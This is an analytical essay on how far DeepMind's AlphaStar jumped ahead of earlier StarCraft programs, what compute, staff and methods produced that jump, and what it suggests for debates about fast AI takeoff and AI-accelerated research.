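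An AI program achieved a similar result at around the same time in Dota 2, a team video game that also has hidden information and long matches. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players. But it played a simplified version of the game with only some of the characters, so its level isn't directly comparable with AlphaStar's.

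### How common are jumps?

Across technology in general, AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. The stricter standard removes many of these. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and just ten events were responsible:

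| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
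| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Maximum working temperature | 140 |

AlphaStar's jump of ten to fifty years is small compared with any of these. Besides the ten, Grace counts five events that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and another 48 that departed from trends too unclear to make the departures remarkable. AlphaStar most likely belongs in this last, much more common group.

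The assumed shape of a trend can greatly change how early an event appears, even for an event on the main list such as the Great Eastern. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship, which was about five times as heavy as any before it. It came around 400 years early measured against steady exponential growth in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, close to a curve that would have gone to infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. There is too little data on StarCraft bots to show the shape of their trend.

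The 32% figure overstates how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then investigated the promising ones. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as roughly an upper limit for technology in general. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the researchers studied some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

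Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that progress had been discontinuous in 19, might have been in 13, and probably had not been in 18. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the technologies. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, he estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large and robust jump at some point.

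Sempere's list is a fairer sample, but his judgements are less rigorous. He mostly relied on encyclopedia articles instead of measuring trends, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of his technologies. He thought seven of them plausibly had big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, so his assumption that a third of his jumps would hold up was reasonable for so small a comparison. He also thought that requiring robust evidence excluded real jumps with poor data. For example, book prices fell steeply after printing was invented in Europe, but the earlier trend is too ambiguous for AI Impacts to count the fall as a clear discontinuity.

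AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend. Many of its trends include long periods of ancient history with hardly any data, which lowers the average. Sempere counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later, and estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Combined with his estimate that 10% of technologies jump, this also gives a technology picked at random about a one in a thousand chance per year.

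These rates are for much larger jumps than AlphaStar's, so they can't show how unusual its jump was. Jumps of AlphaStar's probable size are common in AI Impacts' collection, where more than half the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. But StarCraft has the same selection problem. People discuss AlphaStar because its progress looked sudden, and they suggested the Great Eastern and the atomic bomb to AI Impacts for the same reason. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts investigated, chess and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years.

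### How fast do people improve?

Human players' progress is another possible comparison, but the ladder is a poor measure of it. A league shows where someone stands among other players, and Blizzard aims to keep the share of players in each league fixed. If everyone improved by the same amount, nobody would move up. Ratings alone therefore wouldn't show whether a professional rated 6,300 in 2019 was much stronger than one with the same rating a few years earlier.

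StarCraft II came out in 2010, so nobody had played it for more than about nine years when DeepMind calculated TLO's rating of 6,334 in 2019. A player who began at the Elite AI's level and reached TLO's in that time gained at least 400 points a year on average. Some professionals already knew Brood War or similar games, so they would have started at a higher level and gained fewer points a year. Even so, a talented person apparently improved faster than the whole field of StarCraft bots did before AlphaStar.

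Such a climb is unusual. By Blizzard's targets, half of all ranked players are in Gold or below at any time, and only 4% reach Master. Professionals are the few who kept improving after others levelled off or quit, so their pace is a poor guide to how quickly an average player would climb with the same practice.

AlphaStar learned StarCraft in much less calendar time than a human would, but with much more practice. The 2018 agents each played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft in two weeks, while a person who played eight hours a day for nine years would accumulate three years' worth. Even after learning from human games, the agents needed up to about 65 times as much experience as this very dedicated human. DeepMind could fit that much play into two weeks only because it ran thousands of games at once.

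Professional play also improves as a whole, as players invent strategies and others learn to beat them. DeepMind compared this history to the changing strategies in its league. The comparison is useful, but the league didn't have to repeat the human history. AlphaStar got a head start by imitating human play, just as a newcomer in 2019 could watch recordings of the best players and copy openings that had taken the community years to work out.

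## What produced the jump: computing power, staff, data and new methods

DeepMind put far more computing power and staff into StarCraft than earlier teams had. It also had better methods, a large supply of human games and an interface that Blizzard maintained. AlphaStar seems to have needed all of these. It used an enormous amount of computing power for a StarCraft program, but a normal amount for one of a leading laboratory's biggest projects, and most of that power would have been of little use without the human games.

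### How much computing power AlphaStar used

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), which are processors that Google designs for neural networks. In total, the training used 384 TPUs for about 16,900 TPU-days. Google had unveiled this generation only in May 2018, and The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) calculated from Google's claims that a full installation was roughly eight times as powerful as one of the previous generation.

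To convert TPU-days into arithmetic operations, one has to know what counts as a TPU, because people use the word both for a single chip and for a device with four chips. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives each chip two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion operations a second. For each agent, DeepMind used 16 eight-core devices to choose moves in practice games and a 128-core learner to update the network. That is 256 cores, or eight for each of the 32 TPUs, so each TPU must have been a four-chip device. At full speed, the whole run would have performed

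384 devices × 4 chips × 123 × 10^12 operations a second × 3.8 million seconds ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

Training never keeps the chips fully busy, and DeepMind didn't publish how busy they were. If they ran at one third of peak speed, a common guess for projects of this kind, training took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in total.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks computing trends in AI, seem to use a lower figure. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) list the models they believe took more than 10^23 operations to train, and the list includes no game-playing program after the AlphaGo versions of 2017. Counting each TPU as one chip would give AlphaStar about 6 × 10^22, which may explain its absence. The total would also fall below 10^23 if the chips averaged less than 14% of their peak speed, which is possible. Overall, AlphaStar seems to have taken around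 10^23 operations, and probably somewhat more.

Some estimates for the December 2018 version are much higher. One, 2.4 × 10^24, assumes that all 600 or so agents in that league trained for the full 14 days on 16 TPUs each. Most of them were saved copies that had stopped learning, so the estimate is almost certainly far too high.

Besides TPUs, each agent in the 2019 league used the equivalent of 150 ordinary 28-core processors to play 16,000 games at a time. Together, the twelve agents played 192,000 games at once on about 50,000 cores.

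The Register (2019) priced the TPUs at Google's public rate of $8 an hour and got about $3.2 million. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an outside estimate of $12 million and warns that such figures are rough. DeepMind and Google have the same owner, so DeepMind's real cost was probably below the public price. But The Register's calculation leaves out the ordinary processors, and a price for the final run excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

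### Compared with earlier StarCraft teams

The early AIIDE competitions used 20 computers in an undergraduate laboratory, only to play the games. Most of the bots had little or nothing to train. Of the programs described so far, Tencent's TStarBot1 was the first that needed substantial training, and it trained on 1,920 games at a time, a hundredth as many as AlphaStar.

The difference in staff was also large. The *Nature* paper has 42 authors and credits 31 of them with designing and building AlphaStar. Others contributed software engineering, management or knowledge of StarCraft. Several of the 42, including David Silver and Aja Huang, had worked on AlphaGo. If all 31 had worked full time for the three years between the project's announcement and the paper, they would have put in more than 90 years of work. The true figure is probably well below that, but many of the leading Brood War bots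 each had a single programmer, who often worked on the bot as a hobby.

DeepMind also had expert help. TLO was a member of the team, and the paper's acknowledgements name MaNa and another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, for their advice. They also name four people at Blizzard. *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?* (Weber, 2019) lists three resources that most academics lacked: massive computing power, a properly supported interface and large sets of human games. Weber had organised the first AIIDE competition and knew the alternative well, a Brood War interface that outsiders had built by reverse-engineering the game. It had bugs that nobody at Blizzard was going to fix.

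Two of Weber's three advantages were largely available to other teams. Blizzard's StarCraft II interface was public from August 2017, and the replays that AlphaStar imitated were public too. Any team could have trained on them, and Tencent later did. Other teams could not easily get the computing power, dozens of experienced researchers or direct contact with Blizzard's engineers.

### Was AlphaStar above the computing trend?

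The computing power used to train AlphaStar was far above the trend for ordinary AI projects and roughly on the trend for the largest ones. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the computing power used to train more than 120 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. It doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and about every six months after that. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training a group of models that used 10 to 100 times as much computing power as other projects of the time. Within this group, the amount doubled about every ten months.

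Extended to October 2019, these fitted trends give about 7 × 10^20 operations for an ordinary project and about 10^23 for a flagship project. Depending on the estimate, AlphaStar used perhaps 100 to 350 times as many operations as the ordinary project, and between half and about twice as many as the flagship one.

The comparison depends on treating the flagship projects as a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues think this fits the data best, but they chose the group partly by eye and say that other interpretations are possible. OpenAI researchers had earlier fitted a single trend to all the systems from 2012 to 2018 and found that computing power doubled every 3.4 months. If that pace had continued for the two years after AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that learned only from self-play, the largest project of late 2019 would have used more than 100 times as much computing power as AlphaStar.

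The figures below for other systems come from Epoch AI. AlphaStar's figure is the one-third estimate worked out above.

| System | Date | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| RoBERTa Large, a language model | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | about 2.4 × 10^23 |
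| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

AlphaGo Zero belongs near AlphaStar in this table. Sevilla and colleagues report an estimate that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 floating-point operations. By that estimate, DeepMind had already used about as much computing power on Go in 2017 as it used on StarCraft two years later.

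The computing power used for game-playing systems as a group shows no clear trend. Sevilla and colleagues studied 13 such systems, and the range of doubling times that fits them is so wide that it includes no growth at all. They suggest that this may be because different games need different amounts of computing power, or because nobody pushed the field forward steadily. Either way, nobody could have predicted from computing budgets for games when a company would spend this much on StarCraft.

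### Adjusting for hardware

After AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui, Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called it a sudden jump in strength. A sceptical reply was that people were comparing the best a small team could do on modest hardware with the best a large company could do by spending heavily. A heavily funded program will look like a leap if all the earlier results came from small teams. To judge the new method, one should ask how well the old methods would have done with the same computers, data and staff.

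AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones. In DeepMind's own tests, changing the hardware alone moved the program from about 2,200 Elo, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook had used neural networks to raise their own Go program by two or three ranks in a few months. If AlphaGo's jump came partly from its hardware and staff, it was still impressive but less of a break than it seemed, and forecasters should have expected some improvement over the old trend once a company committed serious resources.

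Part of the argument carries over to AlphaStar. The earlier StarCraft record came almost entirely from students, hobbyists and small research groups, so it was a poor guide to what a large laboratory could do. The estimate that AlphaStar came ten to fifty years early is based on those teams' rate of progress, so it reflects how little anyone had spent on StarCraft before as much as it reflects DeepMind's methods.

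But extra hardware helps differently in the two games. AlphaGo used its hundreds of processors during the game to search through possible moves. The older Go programs searched too, so they could also have used more machines. AlphaStar did almost all its heavy computation beforehand, and each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card when it played on the ladder. A fair comparison would require training the earlier bots for 44 days on DeepMind's hardware.

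Most earlier StarCraft programs could have done little with more computing power. A scripted bot follows the same script on any number of machines, and UAlbertaBot could only learn which opening to choose from those Churchill's team had written. TStarBot1 would have benefited more, because it learned by playing. But its designers had fixed how its units fought, so more practice could not have taught it to retreat one damaged soldier while the others kept shooting at a carefully chosen target. It would also have needed better opponents than the built-in ones it could already beat. AlphaStar's gain over earlier methods was therefore probably large even after adjusting for hardware, though nobody has measured it.

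### Why money was not enough

DeepMind's own history is the best evidence that computing power alone did not produce the jump. In August 2017 its learning agents could not win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent, although DeepMind had enough computers to train AlphaGo Zero that same year. The 2017 agents were an early baseline, and DeepMind probably trained them on much less hardware than it later gave AlphaStar. But an agent that loses track of its own base almost never wins, so more machines would mostly have produced more games with nothing to learn from.

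When DeepMind tested AlphaStar with parts removed, both the human data and the network design made a very large difference, which supports this reading.

Some of AlphaStar's methods were also recent. The pointer network, which Vinyals helped to invent, dates from 2015, the transformer from 2017 and V-trace from 2018. V-trace lets an agent learn from games played by a slightly older version of itself. Large-scale training needs some correction of this kind because, with thousands of games running at once, the agent has always changed a little by the time its latest games reach the learner. A company spending $10 million on StarCraft in 2014 would have had to invent several of these methods first.

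Computing power still did much of the work. As estimated earlier, AlphaStar's Protoss agent was only about 540 points stronger than the best earlier program after imitation alone, and it gained almost 2,700 more in the league, where the hardware requirements were greatest. The ladder tests also give a rough idea of what a smaller budget would have bought:

| Training | Average rating | Gain per day |
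|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 | |
| After 27 days in the league | about 5,500 | about 67 |
| After 44 days in the league | 6,053 | about 32 |

The middle rating is approximate because it comes from that version's position in the top 0.5% of players, and DeepMind ended the test while the ratings were still climbing. If it is about right, stopping training with two fifths of it left would have lowered AlphaStar's final rating by around 500 points. AlphaStar would have been clearly weaker but would still have beaten nearly everyone on the ladder.

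Weber reached a similar view within days of the first matches. He attributed the result to "clever design and massive compute", and was most impressed that AlphaStar kept improving as DeepMind gave it more experience. Many earlier systems had stopped improving long before their owners ran out of machines. The new methods mattered largely because they made it worthwhile to spend so much on computing power.

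Weber advised researchers who wanted to work on the largest challenges to join a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI. He suggested that academics look for smaller problems or for learning methods that need less computing power.

### Later programs needed much less

Other teams soon built strong StarCraft II programs with far smaller budgets. Their results help distinguish the resources needed to reach AlphaStar's level from those DeepMind used to reach it first.

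Tencent's TStarBot-X, which beat two Grandmaster players, is the clearest case. It trained for 57 days at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed, which gave it about 1/56 of the experience AlphaStar had in 44 days. The comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because TStarBot-X played under easier conditions and its developers reduced the computing power it needed partly by adding more human expertise.

SCC, a program that Wang and colleagues described in 2020, reportedly needed about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power or less, and beat Grandmaster players in test matches and leading professionals at a live event. In 2023, Huang and colleagues at Tencent presented ROA-Star, which improved the league. They gave the exploiters specific goals to make the search for weaknesses more systematic, and trained the agents to infer an opponent's strategy during the game. One of the main criticisms of AlphaStar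 was that it adapted poorly to opponents. Huang and colleagues call their agent superhuman and say it took orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar.

Imitation improved as well. DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* trained agents only on recorded human games. The best of them won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's original imitation agent. By the rating formula, that is a gain of about 730 points from better use of recorded games. An open-source project called DI-star also released a trained Zerg agent that anyone can download and play against.

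Costs therefore fell by a factor of ten or more within about a year of AlphaStar's publication, although the programs differ too much for an exact figure. Later teams had an advantage because they knew the approach worked, could copy most of the design and did not have to pay for DeepMind's failed experiments. Their low costs suggest that DeepMind's first successful run used considerably more computing power than Grandmaster play requires, but they don't show that a small team could have made the original discovery.

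### A faster trend or a single step?

StarCraft AI took one large step in 2018 and 2019, and the public record shows no faster trend after it. In a faster trend, programs would have kept gaining hundreds of rating points a year beyond AlphaStar. Later teams mostly reached a similar level with fewer resources. Some may have gone higher, but none published a ladder test like DeepMind's, which covered all three races and used opponents who didn't know they were facing a program. Results against a few chosen professionals aren't enough to tell whether these agents were stronger than AlphaStar, or by how much.

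This is probably more because researchers lost interest than because the method had reached its limit. AlphaStar was still improving when its training ended, but DeepMind and the rest of the field then moved on. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations by early 2024. Of these, 69 were language models, and the only game-playing programs were the two AlphaGo versions from 2017. The largest language models in early 2024 had used about 200 times as much computing power as AlphaStar.

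Commercial value seems the most likely reason. Sevilla and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought their owner a lot of publicity, which might have justified the cost, while OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. A second StarCraft program only slightly better than the first would have brought much less publicity and no more income.

### Language models play StarCraft

Language models have since played StarCraft too and, unlike AlphaStar, they can do so without any practice games. They learn mainly by predicting text, which includes many strategy guides and discussions of the game.

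In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma and colleagues built a text version of the game to test language models. A program turns the current position into a written report, and the model answers with orders such as training a certain unit or launching an attack. Ordinary scripts handle the details and control the units in battle. A language model is too slow to respond to every moment of a real-time game, so the system condenses several reports into one summary, which the model uses to make its next decisions.

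Most of the ten models that Ma and colleagues tested could beat the built-in opponent at level 5, two levels below the Elite AI. Versions with extra training on StarCraft performed about as well as Gold-level human players in live matches, which is more than 3,000 rating points below AlphaStar. Part of that performance came from the scripts, and the division of labour between models and scripts was close to the one in TStarBot1.

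These models were much weaker at StarCraft than AlphaStar, but a lack of computing power was not the reason. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, almost 90 times the estimate for AlphaStar. Nearly all of that computation went into learning other things, and the model gained a passable understanding of StarCraft strategy in the process. Ma and colleagues tested early models of this kind, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best language models of 2026 would play.

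## What the jump suggests about fast takeoff

The best-known argument that uses a game-playing program as evidence for a fast takeoff is about Go, not StarCraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, sees AlphaGo as evidence that AI can become far more capable with little warning. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, thinks such jumps happen mainly in areas where few people had been working. They debated this at length in writing in September 2021. AlphaStar fits Christiano's explanation well, but general-purpose AI has since improved so quickly that steady progress is much less reassuring than it sounds.

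### From Go to takeoff

Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every AI system shares most of its parts with earlier ones. AlphaGo relied mainly on standard techniques and added only a little that was new.
2. Earlier programs with many of the same parts were much worse at Go, and AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength.
3. So a small technical addition can bring a large gain in capability. Steady progress in the ingredients doesn't guarantee steady progress in what AI can do.
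4. General intelligence may depend on an addition of this kind. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants.
5. So AI could go from modestly useful to overwhelmingly capable before the world has seen much in between.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on this argument, asks whether Go ability also jumped inside DeepMind and how good the second-best design was. DeepMind's tests of the network's parts against the Elite AI partly answer these questions for AlphaStar. By the rating formula, adding the pointer network raised the rating by about 630 points, and adding the transformer raised it by about 520. If earlier bots gained 100 points a year, each addition equaled five or six years of progress.

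This is decent evidence for step 3, although the conversion is rough because it relies on games against one scripted opponent. Both components were already public, so a single borrowed idea apparently produced as much progress as years of ordinary work. But good components alone did not get AlphaStar to Grandmaster, since most of its lead came from league training.

Neither game supports step 4, which Yudkowsky bases on human evolution. Natural selection made fairly few changes to the brain of an ape-like ancestor, and the resulting brain could do far more than the toolmaking and social competition that had shaped it. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for general usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to produce it, so they should find weak forms of general ability early and improve them gradually. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that AI might develop differently from human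 intelligence, not that it will.

### Crowded and neglected fields

Christiano explains jumps by how many people are working on a problem. If only a few hobbyists are trying, many useful improvements go unmade for years, and the first serious team can make them all at once. If many well-funded groups are competing, someone makes each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so each new system is only slightly better than the last. Because valuable technologies attract competitors, he expects large jumps to be rarest in the technologies that matter most.

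He also thought people exaggerated how far Go programs had jumped. He estimated that they had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this figure because AlphaZero used more hardware during games and because self-play tends to inflate ratings. He ended up at about ten years, which he admitted was much more than his first estimate of about five.

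StarCraft fits Christiano's explanation closely because the jump came when one rich laboratory entered a field of hobbyists and small research groups. Chess fits too, since many developers competed for decades and their programs' ratings rose smoothly.

Deciding what counts as a field is difficult. StarCraft bots were a neglected field in 2017, but deep learning for games was a busy one, with DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook and Tencent all working on it. After almost any surprise, a defender of the theory can say that the crucial technique had been neglected. If a small group built AGI by an unusual method, for instance, the defender could say that few people had worked on that method, even though many had worked on AI.

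Christiano responds by looking at tasks that people already care about. A new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it overtakes the old one. An observer can then track the performance of both and estimate when the new technique will pull ahead.

The StarCraft record supports only half of this. DeepMind's weak agents of 2017 made the new technique visible 16 months before it beat a professional. But DeepMind published no ratings in between, so nobody outside the company could have drawn the second curve. Christiano acknowledged that large private projects can look like jumps to outsiders if they are kept quiet long enough, but he thought such cases were becoming rarer.

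Yudkowsky replies that major inventions often come from a prototype developed outside the mainstream of a large industry. The world spent heavily on transport before the Wright brothers flew and on weapons before the first nuclear reactor, but little of the money went to the approach that mattered. Companies were likewise spending billions on better software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo. He thinks Christiano imagines a world where investors already know and have funded every promising path.

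Christiano points out that the Wright brothers' aircraft had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation became a crowded industry along the way. Atlantic crossings support his point, since aircraft improved for 16 years before they took the record from ships. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him. He calls them the outer limit of what seems plausible for AI, and notes that the country that built them already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. That is a reason to doubt that a tiny group will build something similar in secret, but it also shows that heavy spending on a field doesn't rule out a huge jump.

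AI Impacts takes a position closer to Christiano's. In 2018, it reviewed arguments for a large discontinuity in progress around the arrival of AGI. Large jumps are rare in technology generally, and it found no argument convincing enough to consider one much more likely for AGI than for any other technology, though it treated the question as open. Yudkowsky would reject the comparison because he expects AGI to behave unlike other technologies.

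### The bet they could agree on

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions that would test their disagreement before a takeoff began. They settled on a bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

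Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so in theory an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano thought this update would be too large, since neither of them had studied the question very carefully. He also said in advance that the bet was a poor test of his theory about crowded fields, because little money had gone into automated theorem proving. The bet's result would therefore be consistent with his explanation of Go.

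He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from about 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow growth of models does. If that is right, a company can speed up progress a good deal by deciding to try harder, which is roughly what DeepMind did in StarCraft.

### One game and many tasks

A StarCraft rating measures a single skill. Becoming a Grandmaster did not help AlphaStar write software or plan an experiment. Issawiki attributes a related objection to the economist Robin Hanson. Go is a narrow technology, he argues, whereas a city or a country has to do well at many tasks. A jump in one task does little for the city or country as a whole.

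If an economy depends on 1,000 equally important tasks and AI makes 36 years' worth of progress at once on one of them, the average advances by 36/1,000 of a year, or about 13 days. The overall trend would still look smooth even with many large jumps, if they came at different times.

The calculation fails if one technique improves hundreds of tasks at once, or if some tasks matter far more than others, as nuclear weapons did among military technologies. A general-purpose model can write code, solve mathematics problems and summarise research, so a better training method can improve all of these together. Its tasks also include AI research, which could matter far more than the others. General-purpose models are therefore much better evidence about takeoff than AlphaStar is.

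### Levels and rates in general-purpose AI

AlphaStar raised the level of StarCraft programs in one jump, with no sign that progress sped up in the years after. General-purpose AI has shown both a jump and faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on unusual machine learning problems, and the length of software tasks that models can complete.

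The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the later ones, so that no curve would score well just for matching the data used to fit it. They then added another result and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, the unusual machine learning problems, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI warns that several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, and that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate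 on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

This result fits poorly with a simple version of either theory. AI was already the most competitive field in technology when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and a change of method still broke the trend. But the initial jump was small enough that the faster improvement that followed soon mattered more. Some of Christiano's critics had suggested this pattern in 2021, arguing that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than what exists but then improves faster.

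The measure of software tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes skilled people when the model completes it in half of its attempts. The horizon for o3, a leading OpenAI model in 2025, was about 110 minutes. This doesn't mean o3 worked for 110 minutes or could replace a person for that long.

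Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

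| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent trend, November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The periods overlap and METR has changed its tasks, so the table is only a rough guide to when progress sped up. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about ten times a year and expected it to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

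Individual releases have stayed fairly close to these trends. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, looked more abrupt. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

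By AI Impacts' formula, this step was a jump of about half a year. Going from five hours to 12 takes about 1.3 doublings, or nearly nine months at the old seven-month pace, but it happened in two and a half. METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would make the jump only about two years. AlphaStar's jump was at least several times larger.

That comparison makes progress in general-purpose AI look more gradual than it is, because the formula measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, which was already very fast. To come ten years early, Opus 4.6 would have needed a horizon of more than 700,000 hours, or over three centuries of full-time human work. A much smaller jump could overwhelm society. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold works well for ships and bridges, but the absence of ten-year jumps isn't very reassuring in a field that grows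 several times over each year.

The horizon is also a weaker guide to performance on work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A fast takeoff would probably require AI to choose research directions well, which is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program when the correct answer is known.

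### When AI works on AI

The most important difference between AlphaStar and the AI in takeoff scenarios is that AlphaStar did no AI research. Its league had a kind of feedback loop, since better agents gave each other better practice. But people designed the network and the training method, and the agents could not change either. The loop also weakened in the later part of league training, when AlphaStar's daily rating gains roughly halved.

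If AI improves AI research, each gain can make the next one come sooner. Whether it does depends on two quantities. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies the effective research effort by f, but the next doubling takes h times as much effort because the easy improvements have gone. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of h/f. Here are two invented cases, each starting with a doubling that takes 12 months:

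- **f = 2 and h = 1.5:** each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last: 12 months, 9, 6.8, 5.1 and so on. The total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are.
- **f = 1.5 and h = 2:** each doubling takes a third longer than the last: 12 months, 16, 21, 28 and so on. AI helps with the research, but progress still slows down.

Physical limits would stop growth in the first case long before infinity. But the example shows how a feedback loop could produce a takeoff without any single large invention. AlphaStar's results are almost no evidence about how likely such a takeoff is, because they don't measure f or h for AI research.

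Yudkowsky thinks a modest change in such a loop can have enormous effects, and compares it to a nuclear reactor. Suppose two reactors have nearly identical designs, but each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last in one and 1.001 times as large in the other. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about one 22,000th of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

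Christiano doesn't dispute that AI could speed up its own improvement, but he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come years before AI that is great at it. People and AI together would then already be making faster progress by the time AI takes over the work. If capability had been doubling once a year, he would expect the next doublings to take six months, then three. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between mediocre and great could be five days instead of five years.

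There is now direct evidence on this from inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how its own researchers use AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

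The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the heaviest users' computing cost as much as $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), said that people set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

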